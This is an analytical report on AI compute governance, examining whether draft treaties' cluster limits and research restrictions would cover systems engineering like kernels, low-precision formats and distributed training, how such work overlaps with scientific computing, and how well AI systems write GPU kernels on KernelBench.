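Drafters could set a limit on cluster size that would hold even with perfect software. At 100% utilization in FP4, 16 H100-equivalents would take six months to perform 10^24 operations. To ensure that this takes at least two years, the limit would have to be 4 H100-equivalents. Better kernels could not shorten that time, although new chips that support formats with even fewer bits could.

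It would also help to replace TPP with a unit closer to the evidence, such as operations per second in a chip's fastest format. TPP counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation because it has a quarter of the bits, but in training experiments an FP4 operation was worth 80 to 90% as much as a BF16 operation. TPP therefore greatly undervalues low-precision circuits for training. The new limit could be the FP8 speed of 16 H100s, about 31,700 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, a cluster at that limit would need at least two years for 10^24 operations, whatever format it used. However, the limit would overrate chips whose low-precision circuits are useful only for running finished models.

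Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but conclude that these measures are too complex and variable to trigger a pause, though they could support later checks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions effective compute as a way to account for better algorithms. Using effective compute would make a cap on operations more durable, but it wouldn't fix the cluster limit, because an exact kernel doesn't raise effective compute when analysts calculate it from operations.

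Most of these rules allow for revision:

| Rule | Who can revise it, and when |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can update the threshold without a full vote in Parliament |
| SB 53 | California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes |
| 2023 draft treaty | The member states review the cap at least once a year |
| MIRI draft agreement | The head of the technical body can change limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days |

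Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the EU procedure, and the National Law Review describes California's. The California State Assembly notes that the department only advises the Legislature, so a change to SB 53 could take much longer than a year, even with a yearly review. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

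Regulators also need to know when to change a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of benchmarks and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute. If regulators measured compute in operations, they would miss the gains from exact kernels. To keep a cluster limit up to date, they would also have to measure how fast the best available software can train a model on a cluster of the permitted size.

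A lower cluster limit is harder to enforce. Reducing it from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would fully offset a move from FP8 to FP4 at the same utilization. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facility required gets smaller. A lower limit has less effect on enforcement in known facilities, because inspectors monitor each chip there individually.

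Systems efficiency would use up this room for revision much more slowly than better learning algorithms would. If the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, regulators would have to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years to keep pace. If systems work alone made training 1.2x more efficient each year, about the rate at which utilization rose between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, the same reduction would take 15 years, and utilization would reach its ceiling long before then.

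## Would existing draft definitions of restricted research cover this work?

The 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil counts nearly all systems engineering as algorithmic improvement but restricts no research. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would restrict most systems engineering. The MIRI draft agreement could restrict very little of this work or a large part of it, depending on what "computational resources" means.

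### What the drafts restrict

Miotti and Wasil define an algorithmic improvement as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either raises capabilities or reduces the "computational resources, data, time, or cost" of developing advanced AI. A kernel that shortens a training run by a day saves time and money, so it qualifies whether or not it reduces the number of operations.

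However, the treaty never uses the defined term again. Its bans apply to AI systems, mainly those above a compute threshold, so anyone could keep writing and publishing faster kernels. Article 3, as summarized in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), lowers the thresholds over time to account for better algorithms. Lowering them makes sense for learning algorithms that get more out of each operation, but not for exact kernels, which leave a cap on operations as strict as before.

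The website draft restricts research on improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It sets no minimum size, so a 1% speedup would count. A separate clause restricts training methods that are distributed, decentralized, or optimized for consumer hardware. Read literally, "distributed" covers any training spread over several chips, including ZeRO inside a single data center, though "decentralized" beside it suggests that the drafters had separate sites in mind. The wording may not support such a close reading, since *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the text as illustrative and says the drafters are not well versed in international law.

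The MIRI draft agreement also covers research in an Article VIII, but its wording is narrower. It restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI systems only if they would bring capabilities much closer to superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to build such systems. It restricts distributed training methods only if they would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities or were optimized specifically to evade the FLOP thresholds. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research doesn't advance general capabilities.

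Both drafts also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Designing the circuits that let the H100 multiply 8-bit numbers would therefore have been restricted research, whether or not the drafts cover the software that uses them.

### A list that names parallelism but not kernels

Article II of the MIRI draft agreement defines "methods used to create frontier models". Its list includes architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods, data curation and generation, parallelism strategies and training algorithms. The list doesn't mention kernels, compilers or number formats, but the definition adds "other training methods" and is explicitly not exhaustive.

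The definition includes parallelism strategies, most of which don't change the result of the computation, so the drafters evidently did not limit "methods" to techniques that change what a model learns. By the same reasoning, the list could include a kernel or an FP8 recipe. But the definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so it would presumably also exclude a kernel used only to run finished models.

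Article VIII of the MIRI draft agreement doesn't use this term. The list may show how the drafters think about training methods, but it doesn't determine what research they restrict. The website's Article VIII does use the term and refers back to its own Article II. The website draft restricts gains in the efficiency of "deployment, or use", but if the term has the same meaning there, the definition excludes many of the techniques that produce such gains.

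### Operations or chip time?

Article II of the MIRI draft agreement defines twenty terms, but not "computational resources". In the earlier example, kernels that raised utilization from 40% to 60% cut chip-hours by a third but left the number of operations unchanged. Article VIII doesn't cover such kernels if "computational resources" means operations, but it might if the term means chip time.

The wording mostly favors a reading based on operation counts. Article VIII calls the FLOP limits "computational thresholds". In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues call computational resources "an available proxy" for capabilities, and they measure those resources by counting operations. Their notes on Article VIII begin with research that would advance capabilities even if training FLOP stayed constant, which an exact kernel would not do.

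The agreement's purpose favors measuring efficiency in chip time rather than operations. In the same notes, Scher and colleagues call for a prohibition covering all research that might make AIs "more efficient to train", without specifying efficiency in operations, and warn about dangerous AIs that someone could train on few chips. Elsewhere, they justify the research restrictions by citing improvements in "the algorithms and software" used for training. They restrict more efficient chips partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Faster kernels would have a similar effect, since a hidden project could do the same work with fewer chips.

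A lawyer could use that last point to argue the opposite, because the drafters explicitly restricted efficient chips and could have done the same for efficient software. The operations reading seems the better interpretation of the current text, but a regulator worried about small hidden clusters would have good reason to prefer the other.

### How large is a dramatic reduction?

Even if resources were measured in chip time, a kernel would fall under Article VIII only if it reduced them dramatically, and the draft sets no numerical threshold. The only figures in the paper for comparison are the threefold yearly fall in the operations needed for a given capability and the 7.2-fold saving from the transformer, which it describes as about two years of progress at once.

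Individual systems gains look modest by comparison:

| Innovation | Gain in speed | Equivalent at threefold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, average over many models | 1.41x | under 4 months |
| FlashAttention, in the larger model trained by Sanderson and colleagues | 1.5x | about 4.5 months |
| FP8 instead of BF16, at best | 2x | about 7.5 months |

These improvements have a much larger effect combined than individually. By Whitfill's comparison, systems work since 2019 has made training 17 to 26 times as fast on the same chips, which is a dramatic gain. So it matters whether officials judge each improvement alone or as part of a continuing effort.

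Judging each gain alone would also exempt much ordinary research on learning algorithms, which tends to advance in small steps. That would defeat the purpose of the article, since Scher and colleagues list "the fast grind of algorithmic progress" among the main reasons for restricting research. Officials would probably have to add up small gains. If they also measured resources in chip time, most serious work on training kernels would be restricted.

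Regulators could also argue that a kernel is restricted even if it fits none of the categories listed in Article VIII. The article limits the restrictions to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and then says what restricted research "includes", which suggests that the listed categories may not be the only ones. Regulators could argue that a kernel undermines verification if it makes unmonitored clusters much faster.

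### Five cases

The table shows whether each of the three wordings covers ordinary, incremental advances. For the 2023 draft treaty, "covered" means only that the definition includes the work. For the other two drafts, it means the work is restricted research, which officials could monitor or ban.

| Work | 2023 draft treaty | Website draft | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exact attention kernel | Covered: saves time and cost | Covered: makes AI development more efficient | Unclear: saves chip time but no operations |
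| FP8 training recipe | Covered: saves time and cost | Covered: makes AI development more efficient | Unclear: can halve chip time but saves no operations |
| Better pipeline schedule | Covered: saves time and cost | Covered: makes AI development more efficient | Not covered: saves no operations and only a little chip time |
| New release of a general compiler | Unclear: saves time and cost, but may not be an AI technique | Unclear: speeds up training, but may not be a method of creating models | Not covered: saves few operations, and one release seldom brings a dramatic speedup |
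| Low-communication distributed training | Unclear: needs cheaper networks but often more operations | Covered: the draft names distributed training | Covered, if it would work outside monitored facilities at the necessary scale |

The pipeline schedule is the clearest case of a gain too small to meet the MIRI wording. In the earlier eight-stage example, giving each chip four smaller blocks of layers would shorten the run by about 13%, before counting the extra communication. A first pipeline system would be harder to exclude. Huang and colleagues used GPipe to train a model nearly 300 times as large as one chip could hold without it, and officials might decide that such a system significantly increases capabilities.

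A compiler is hard to classify because its developers don't write it for a particular model. One release might contain a new fusion method, support for another chip and hundreds of bug fixes. Under the website draft, someone would have to decide whether the whole release counts as an improvement to the methods used to create frontier models, or only the parts that speed up training.

Low-communication training shows the opposite pattern from kernels. It fits awkwardly under Miotti and Wasil's definition, because DiLoCo with eight replicas wastes about a fifth of its compute while reducing network communication. It fits more easily under the MIRI draft agreement, because the distributed-training clause depends on where the training could take place rather than how much it costs.

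DiLoCo could also undermine a verification method that Scher and colleagues describe in their notes on Article VII, because it reduces the communication that training needs. Training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables, so that a facility could run existing models but not train new ones. The condition in the clause still leaves room for dispute, since Google has used a DiLoCo variant to connect its own data centers, which would be monitored under the agreement, but the same method could connect hidden ones.

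### The technique whitelist

Article IV of the agreement, like Article VIII, could restrict systems engineering. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article IV allows training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the agreement's technical body. The developer must submit all the training code and data before the run starts. On-site inspectors from the United States and China check the code against the whitelist and must approve the run in writing.

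Because Article VIII's definition is unclear, a developer can argue that nothing in the text restricts a new kernel. Article IV's whitelist instead puts the burden on the developer, who has to show that the technical body has approved the kernel. This requirement applies only if a kernel counts as a "technique", which the draft also leaves unclear.

Approving kernels one by one would be impractical because a compiler generates new kernels for each model, and autotuning can select different versions on different chips. The technical body could instead approve the function. For example, it could approve exact attention computed by any kernel whose outputs match a reference implementation within a set tolerance. New kernels that met this test would need no further approval. Sparse attention would need separate approval, and the cruder exponential that Stashuk and colleagues used might too.

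The technical body would also pre-approve a set of small changes that developers could make during a run. Other changes would presumably need new approval, which could delay urgent repairs, such as NVIDIA's return to 32-bit gradient sums after its Nemotron 3 Ultra run diverged.

The whitelist restricts the use of new techniques in larger runs, but much research takes place below the threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. The corresponding figure in total operations was about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Exact methods such as ZeRO can need even less compute.

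Low-precision research would be harder to do under the draft. Some failures in 4-bit training appear only after about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A team looking for them would have to train above the threshold, where it could use only approved techniques, so it would need approval for a new format before it could find out whether the format worked. The technical body can authorize exceptions for activities it considers safe, but none of the draft's examples is research into training methods.

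Inspectors would also use the code review to detect forbidden research. Scher and colleagues write that novel methods in a declared run would be evidence that someone had violated the restrictions. This inference is sound for a new optimizer but fails for a new kernel if kernel research is legal. Scher suggests that AI systems could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, and his sample report flags a "novel training algorithm". Someone would still have to specify whether a faster attention kernel counts as a novel training algorithm.

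### The power to restrict precision

Article VII would let the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips in monitored facilities, the rate at which they perform operations, or the numerical precision of those operations. The stated purpose of a precision limit is to distinguish AI from other work.

Suppose a facility claims to use its chips only for scientific simulations that need 32-bit arithmetic. The technical body could require the chips to use only that format. Secretly training a model on the facility's A100s would then take up to 16 times as long, because the Tensor Cores' 16-bit arithmetic would be unavailable. The declared simulations could still run at full speed.

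The power is less useful for separating training from the use of finished models, because developers do both in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The draft mentions limits on bandwidth and operation speed for that purpose instead. Article VII is worded broadly enough that the technical body might also forbid FP4 in AI facilities, but it would have to justify the ban as a verification measure.

Precision limits on operations in declared data centers also don't reach the clusters where low precision matters most to the agreement. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents can stay outside monitored facilities. It needs two years at FP8 to perform 10^24 FLOP, and switching to FP4 could halve that time. Restricting the research, or the chips that support FP4, would affect these clusters.

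### Who can move the boundary

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member state would interpret the categories of restricted research and answer questions from researchers and companies. A team working on kernels could ask for a ruling before starting, although the draft sets no deadline for an answer. The division would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and members would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. The website draft has the same arrangement but uses "banned" instead of "prohibited". Engineers might therefore be able to continue kernel research under supervision even if it were restricted.

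The difference between controlled and prohibited research would matter especially for open-source software. Members may not assist or share prohibited research, and the draft gives teaching, funding and publishing it as examples. Releasing the code of a prohibited kernel would therefore be a violation. Member states would set the penalties, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison.

The boundary could also change quickly, because the technical body's emergency power to revise limits for 30 days also covers the categories of restricted research. The ordinary procedure for changing those categories is less clear. Article VIII refers to the process in Article III, but Article III lists the articles whose implementation the technical body can propose changes to, and Article VIII is not on that list.

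Engineers whose work remained legal might still face some monitoring. Article IX directs each member state to stay in contact with researchers in areas "adjacent to restricted research" and suggests interviews, employment checks and embedded auditors for projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted ones. Kernel teams at former AI developers would fit that description well.

### Proposals from 2026

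MIRI's later papers don't settle which research to restrict. Scher treats the question as out of scope, as does Barnett in *The Closing Window*, though Barnett offers a general test of whether research would make the training threshold less effective. By that test, an exact kernel would weaken the cluster limit that helps enforce the cap on operations, but not the cap itself, so the test has an ambiguity similar to that of "computational resources". The paper by Scher and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, still describes the target as research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification.

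Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, avoids the problem by assuming only a cap on training compute, and accepts that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under it. In a public statement quoted by Jack Clark, signatories including the chief executive of Anthropic ask the U.S. government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement does not define the research those tools would slow.

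*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would prohibit rapid gains driven by automated AI research and require frontier training centers to publish their architectures and training methods, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that frontier companies would have to open-source their algorithms.

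The plan handles bans by making research visible and then negotiating over anything that others object to. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a rule under which everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code. Kernels and number formats would become public with the rest of the code, so nobody would have to classify them in advance. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant wanted penalties for spreading new research findings, which is nearly the opposite of this rule. Another replied that the plan already makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

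Transparency postpones the classification problem until somebody objects to a piece of work. Governments would then need a way to decide whether a faster kernel was acceptable, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having "no actual decision procedures".

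## What outside machine learning depends on the same research?

Programs that simulate molecules, weather and aircraft use many of the same matrix libraries and compilers as AI training, and increasingly the same chips. A restriction on systems engineering could therefore hold back scientists and engineers who never train an AI model. How much it would affect them depends on whether officials can separate the AI-specific work from the rest.

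### Shared libraries and compilers

Most scientific programs multiply matrices by calling a library through a standard interface called BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Physics simulations and PyTorch both use NVIDIA's version, cuBLAS. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) traced the matrix multiplications in four kinds of scientific software, including a solver for large sparse systems of equations and a program for calculating the energies of molecules. Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, so a faster 8-bit kernel doesn't help them directly, but kernels for both formats rely on the same methods of tiling and moving data.

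Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, are also widely used outside machine learning. Molecular simulations use them to calculate long-range electrical forces, and MRI scanners use them to turn measurements into images. FFTW, a Fourier-transform library first released in 1997, times several ways of doing a calculation on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. Scientific software was using this technique, called autotuning, long before PyTorch existed.

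Compilers share even more code. LLVM is an open-source collection of compiler parts that optimizes programs and turns them into machine instructions. Compilers for C++, Rust and Swift use it, and so does Triton, the language in which PyTorch's compiler generates its GPU kernels. MLIR, a newer part of the LLVM project, is for building compilers that work with larger units, such as loops and whole matrices. Google engineers started it for machine learning, but LLVM's compiler for Fortran, the language of many weather and climate models, now uses it too. An improved MLIR optimization could therefore be applied to both an attention kernel and a climate model.

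Ideas have also moved from other fields into AI. Halide, a language for image processing, lets a programmer describe a calculation separately from its schedule, the order in which the computer carries it out. To blur a photo, for example, a program can average each pixel with its horizontal neighbors and then average the results vertically. It can finish the first step for the whole photo before starting the second, or work through small tiles so that the intermediate results stay in fast memory. Working in tiles this way is the same kind of fusion that speeds up neural networks. Google has used Halide to process phone photos, and TVM, a compiler for neural networks, takes its separation of calculation and schedule from Halide.

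### Fewer bits in weather forecasts

Weather models traditionally used 64-bit numbers. In 2021 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved most of the arithmetic in its operational forecasts to 32 bits, which cut the running time by about 40%. The centre used the time saved to increase the number of atmospheric layers from 91 to 137 in its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. As in low-precision AI training, the developers kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

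Restricting research on 8-bit or 4-bit training would not have stopped this change, but restricting all research into more efficient number formats might have.

### Solving equations in mixed precision

Many simulations must solve large systems of linear equations. A mixed-precision solver finds a rough answer in low precision, calculates the remaining error in higher precision, and then uses low precision again to calculate a correction.

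A single equation shows how this works. Suppose a computer has to solve 3x = 2 but can store 1/3 only as 0.3:

| Current x | Remaining error, 2 − 3x | Correction, 0.3 × error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.666 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

Each round adds a correct digit, although the stored value of 1/3 never improves. For a system of n equations, a low-precision factorization of the matrix replaces the stored 1/3. The factorization takes about 2n³/3 operations, while a simple correction takes about 4n². With 10,000 equations, one correction therefore needs less than a thousandth as many operations as the factorization, so fast low-precision circuits can do nearly all the work.

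The HPL-MxP benchmark measures supercomputers' performance using this approach. *HPL-MxP benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2026) describes it as a low-precision factorization followed by corrections based on GMRES, an iterative method for solving linear equations. The older HPL benchmark, which determines a supercomputer's place in the TOP500 ranking, requires double precision.

China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the June 2026 list, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL and 7.92 × 10^18 on HPL-MxP, a gain of 3.6x, according to TOP500 (2026). The U.S. supercomputer Aurora gained 11.5x, reaching 11.64 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL-MxP. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes LineShine's smaller gain largely to its lack of GPUs or other accelerators. Some simulations may gain less than these machines did on the benchmark. The benchmark generates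 its own matrix, and Dongarra and Luszczek found that how the matrix is scaled affects the solution's accuracy.

### How the Ozaki scheme rebuilds precise results

Some programs need an accurate matrix product rather than the solution to a system of equations. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues introduced in 2012, computes one from several low-precision multiplications. It now lets physicists use circuits that chipmakers added for AI.

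Suppose a chip can multiply only whole numbers from 0 to 12 but can add the results exactly. We want to multiply the row (23, 41) by the column (35, 12), which gives one entry of a matrix product. The correct answer is 23 × 35 + 41 × 12 = 1,297.

Ozaki scheme I cuts every number into slices, here its tens and units digits. The row becomes (2, 4) and (3, 1), and the column becomes (3, 1) and (5, 2):

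| Slices multiplied | Calculation | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens × tens | 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tens × units | 2 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Units × tens | 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Units × units | 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17 | 1 | 17 |

The contributions add up to 1,297. On a real chip, the software first scales each row and column by a power of two so the digits line up, then cuts the numbers into slices of up to 8 bits. Tensor Cores multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits without rounding. The software can skip the products with the lowest place values, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 matrix multiplications for p slices. Double precision takes about eight slices, or 36 multiplications.

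Ozaki scheme II needs fewer multiplications because it uses remainders instead of digits. In the example, we can divide every number by 10, 11 and 13 and keep only the remainders:

| Divisor | Row | Column | Product | Remainder of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | 17 | 7 |
| 11 | (1, 8) | (2, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | (10, 2) | (9, 12) | 114 | 10 |

The numbers that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by both 11 and 13 are 10, 153, 296 and so on, in steps of 143. Of these, only 1,297 is below 1,430 and ends in 7. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a single answer if the divisors share no factors and the result is smaller than their product, here 10 × 11 × 13 = 1,430.

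This took three multiplications instead of four, and the saving grows with precision. Real implementations use divisors of up to 256, so the remainders fit in 8 bits. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) reports that scheme II needs 15 to 19 multiplications for double precision, including one to estimate the size of the result.

### How fast it is, and for whom

*EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reached 165 trillion FLOP/s on a B200 with scheme II, compared with 36 trillion for the chip's own double-precision circuits. These figures count the operations in the double-precision multiplication that the scheme replaces, not the 8-bit operations it performs.

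The latest measurements come from Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They used a different implementation of scheme II to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns:

| Chip | Built-in double precision (trillion FLOP/s) | Ozaki scheme II (trillion FLOP/s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | 2.0x |
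| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 3.5x |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 74 | 67x |

The GB300 result is so large because NVIDIA removed most of the chip's double-precision capacity. NVIDIA also slowed the chip's 8-bit integer arithmetic, so the fastest version there uses FP8, a format designed for AI. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) builds double-precision multiplication from FP4 circuits. Some scientific computing therefore depends on the same low-precision kernels as AI training, and it depends on them more as chipmakers remove double-precision circuits.

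But most simulations would gain little from the scheme. Ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined don't spend most of their time on double-precision matrix multiplication. The researchers estimate that the scheme suits less than 10% of scientific computing. It is also slow for small matrices. On matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the most accurate integer version ran at only 29% of the B200's built-in speed. For very large matrices, it can triple the memory needed.

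The Ozaki scheme's accuracy depends on how the user scales the matrices. In one test, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. The built-in circuits still gave the same answer, but the Ozaki results drifted as the range of the powers grew. In ordinary tests, the scheme had the advantage of giving bit-for-bit identical results on all three chips, unlike the built-in circuits.

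All of these researchers work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with strong double-precision circuits, so the company benefits if emulation looks limited. NVIDIA has the opposite interest. It claims 200 trillion FLOP/s for emulated double precision on its Rubin chip, compared with 33 trillion from the built-in circuits. The limits on memory and matrix size follow from how the scheme works and seem reliable. The 10% estimate is weaker because it is based on a small selection of programs.

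### Which work is specific to AI

Lu and colleagues show how AI engineering can benefit physics directly. They built their software on DeepGEMM, a matrix library that DeepSeek wrote for its language models, and used its autotuner to choose block sizes. They added support for 8-bit integers and, for scheme I, fused all the multiplications into one kernel, so the GPU loads each slice from HBM only once. With eight slices, this raises the number of operations per byte 4.5-fold. If the research behind DeepGEMM had been prohibited, Lu and colleagues would have had to build on something else.

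The benefit in the other direction is smaller. AI training has no use for double-precision products, so a finished Ozaki kernel wouldn't speed it up. But the kernel's inner loop multiplies 8-bit matrices, and a better way to keep the Tensor Cores busy there could also work in an AI kernel. An inspector would therefore find it much easier to tell the finished kernels apart than to tell apart the research behind them.

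FP4 training recipes are among the easiest work to separate from research that other fields depend on, because engineers judge them by a model's loss, which a fluid simulation doesn't have. Some of the techniques in these recipes are more general. For example, climate researchers have also tested stochastic rounding.

The backward pass of attention is also specific to machine learning, because a program that doesn't learn has no need for attention gradients. But it has uses outside frontier AI. The European weather center also runs AIFS, a forecasting model that uses attention and was trained on past weather. An exemption for particular applications, like the one in the MIRI draft agreement, wouldn't settle how to treat research on the backward pass, because a faster kernel could be used equally well to train a weather model or a language model.

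Communication libraries are much harder to divide between machine learning and other fields, because many equation solvers add up partial sums across chips at every step, just as data-parallel training does with gradients. MPI, a communication standard for supercomputers, has included this operation, called all-reduce, since the 1990s.

| Work | Main use outside frontier training | Can officials separate it? |
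|---|---|---|
| FP4 training recipes | Smaller neural networks | Yes, from simulation |
| Backward pass of attention | Training scientific models | From simulation, but not from other machine learning |
| Forward pass of attention | Running existing models | From simulation, but not from running models |
| Matrix multiplication | Simulation and running models | Only for particular formats or fused operations |
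| Autotuning and general compilers | Nearly all fast software | Hardly |
| Communication libraries | Simulations on many chips | Hardly |

### Running models that already exist

Companies could still run existing models during a halt to new frontier models, and lower running costs would benefit their users. Officials might exempt kernels written to run existing models, but the same kernels could speed up the forward pass in training, which takes about a third of the operations. If a kernel doubled the speed of the forward pass and the backward pass stayed the same, training would take about 5/6 as long.

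The overlap could be larger, because both passes consist mainly of matrix multiplications, or smaller, because a model generating text processes only a few new tokens at a time. Kernels for generating text are mostly designed to read the weights and stored keys and values faster, which doesn't help much when training on large batches of existing text.

Reinforcement learning removes much of this difference, because the model generates its own answers during training. If generating them took 70% of the time, a kernel that doubled generation speed would shorten the whole run by 35%. Officials could therefore separate some work on running models from work on the main training stage, but hardly any of it from work on reinforcement learning.

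### An earlier control on compilers

Governments have restricted compilers for parallel computers before. Entry 4D003.a in *Category 4*, the computer section of the U.S. export control list as archived in 2008, covered operating systems, development tools and compilers "specially designed" for "multi-data-stream processing" equipment, which handles several streams of data at once. The entry applied only to source code, and the listed reasons for control were national security and anti-terrorism.

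The control didn't last. The *Summary of Changes* from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, lists the definition of "multi-data-stream processing" as deleted in 2008. The United States followed in December 2009 with a rule published on GovInfo, on the grounds that nearly all hardware now supported this kind of processing and much of the software for it was available as source code around the world. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010), a further U.S. rule, removed what was left of entry 4D003.

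The drafters tried to keep the control narrow by tying it to special equipment, but that equipment became common. A definition of AI kernels based on low-precision matrix circuits could become outdated in the same way. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026) already uses 8-bit matrix instructions in Intel and Arm processors for high-precision arithmetic. The old rule is weaker evidence about enforcement, because it restricted exports but not domestic compiler research.

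## What changes when AI systems write the kernels?

AI systems can now write many kernels that used to require a specialist. A halt on frontier AI would probably let people keep running existing models, as Barnett assumes in *The Closing Window*. Those models could therefore keep writing kernels even if the halt stopped kernel engineers from working. How much this would weaken the halt depends on how much the models can speed up real training and whether inspectors could recognize the work.

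### Why kernels suit automation

A program can grade a kernel without human judgment. It checks the kernel's outputs against those of a slow reference implementation, which gives the right answer for any input, and measures how long the kernel takes to run. Each trial is also quick. The example layer from the first section takes 556 microseconds on an H100, so a program can time a new kernel for it a thousand times in about half a second, plus the time to compile it. Testing a new number format takes far more compute, because some failures appear only after the equivalent of about 10,000 H100-hours of training.

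AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, automates this kind of trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An engineer supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database, and a language model proposes changes to them.
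3. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator checks and scores them. For a kernel, the score is its speed.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design. In simpler systems, one model revises one kernel, using compiler error messages and measurements of where the kernel spends its time.

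This feedback makes up for current models' tendency to state wrong things with confidence. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which the model wrote a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to a different chip. The user caught four factual errors, and one round of requested checking turned up four more bugs, including a function that doesn't exist. A compiler would have rejected that function, but a tutorial goes untested unless a reader checks it.

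### How well models do on KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of how well language models write GPU kernels. Its 250 tasks cover 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole models. In each task, a language model receives PyTorch code and has to return a faster version that gives the same outputs. A program then checks that the outputs match on five random inputs and times both versions.

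In early 2025, the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested beat PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best, beat it on 12% of single operations, 36% of sequences of operations and 2% of whole models. Many of the failed kernels crashed or gave wrong answers. Letting models revise their work with feedback raised the best scores from 12% to 43% on single operations, from 36% to 72% on sequences and from 12% to 18% on whole models. DeepSeek-V3's score on sequences rose from 4% to 37% when it had 100 attempts at each, although it never solved one group of 34 convolutions, an operation common in image models.

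Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven newer models on the same tasks in May 2026. By the original rules, kernels from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Under stricter rules they ran at only 0.88 times its speed:

| Model | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88x |
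| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47x |

Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. A setting makes it round the inputs to a 19-bit format called TF32 and use the much faster Tensor Cores. Generated kernels that used the Tensor Cores had looked impressive against a baseline that didn't. Turning the setting on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

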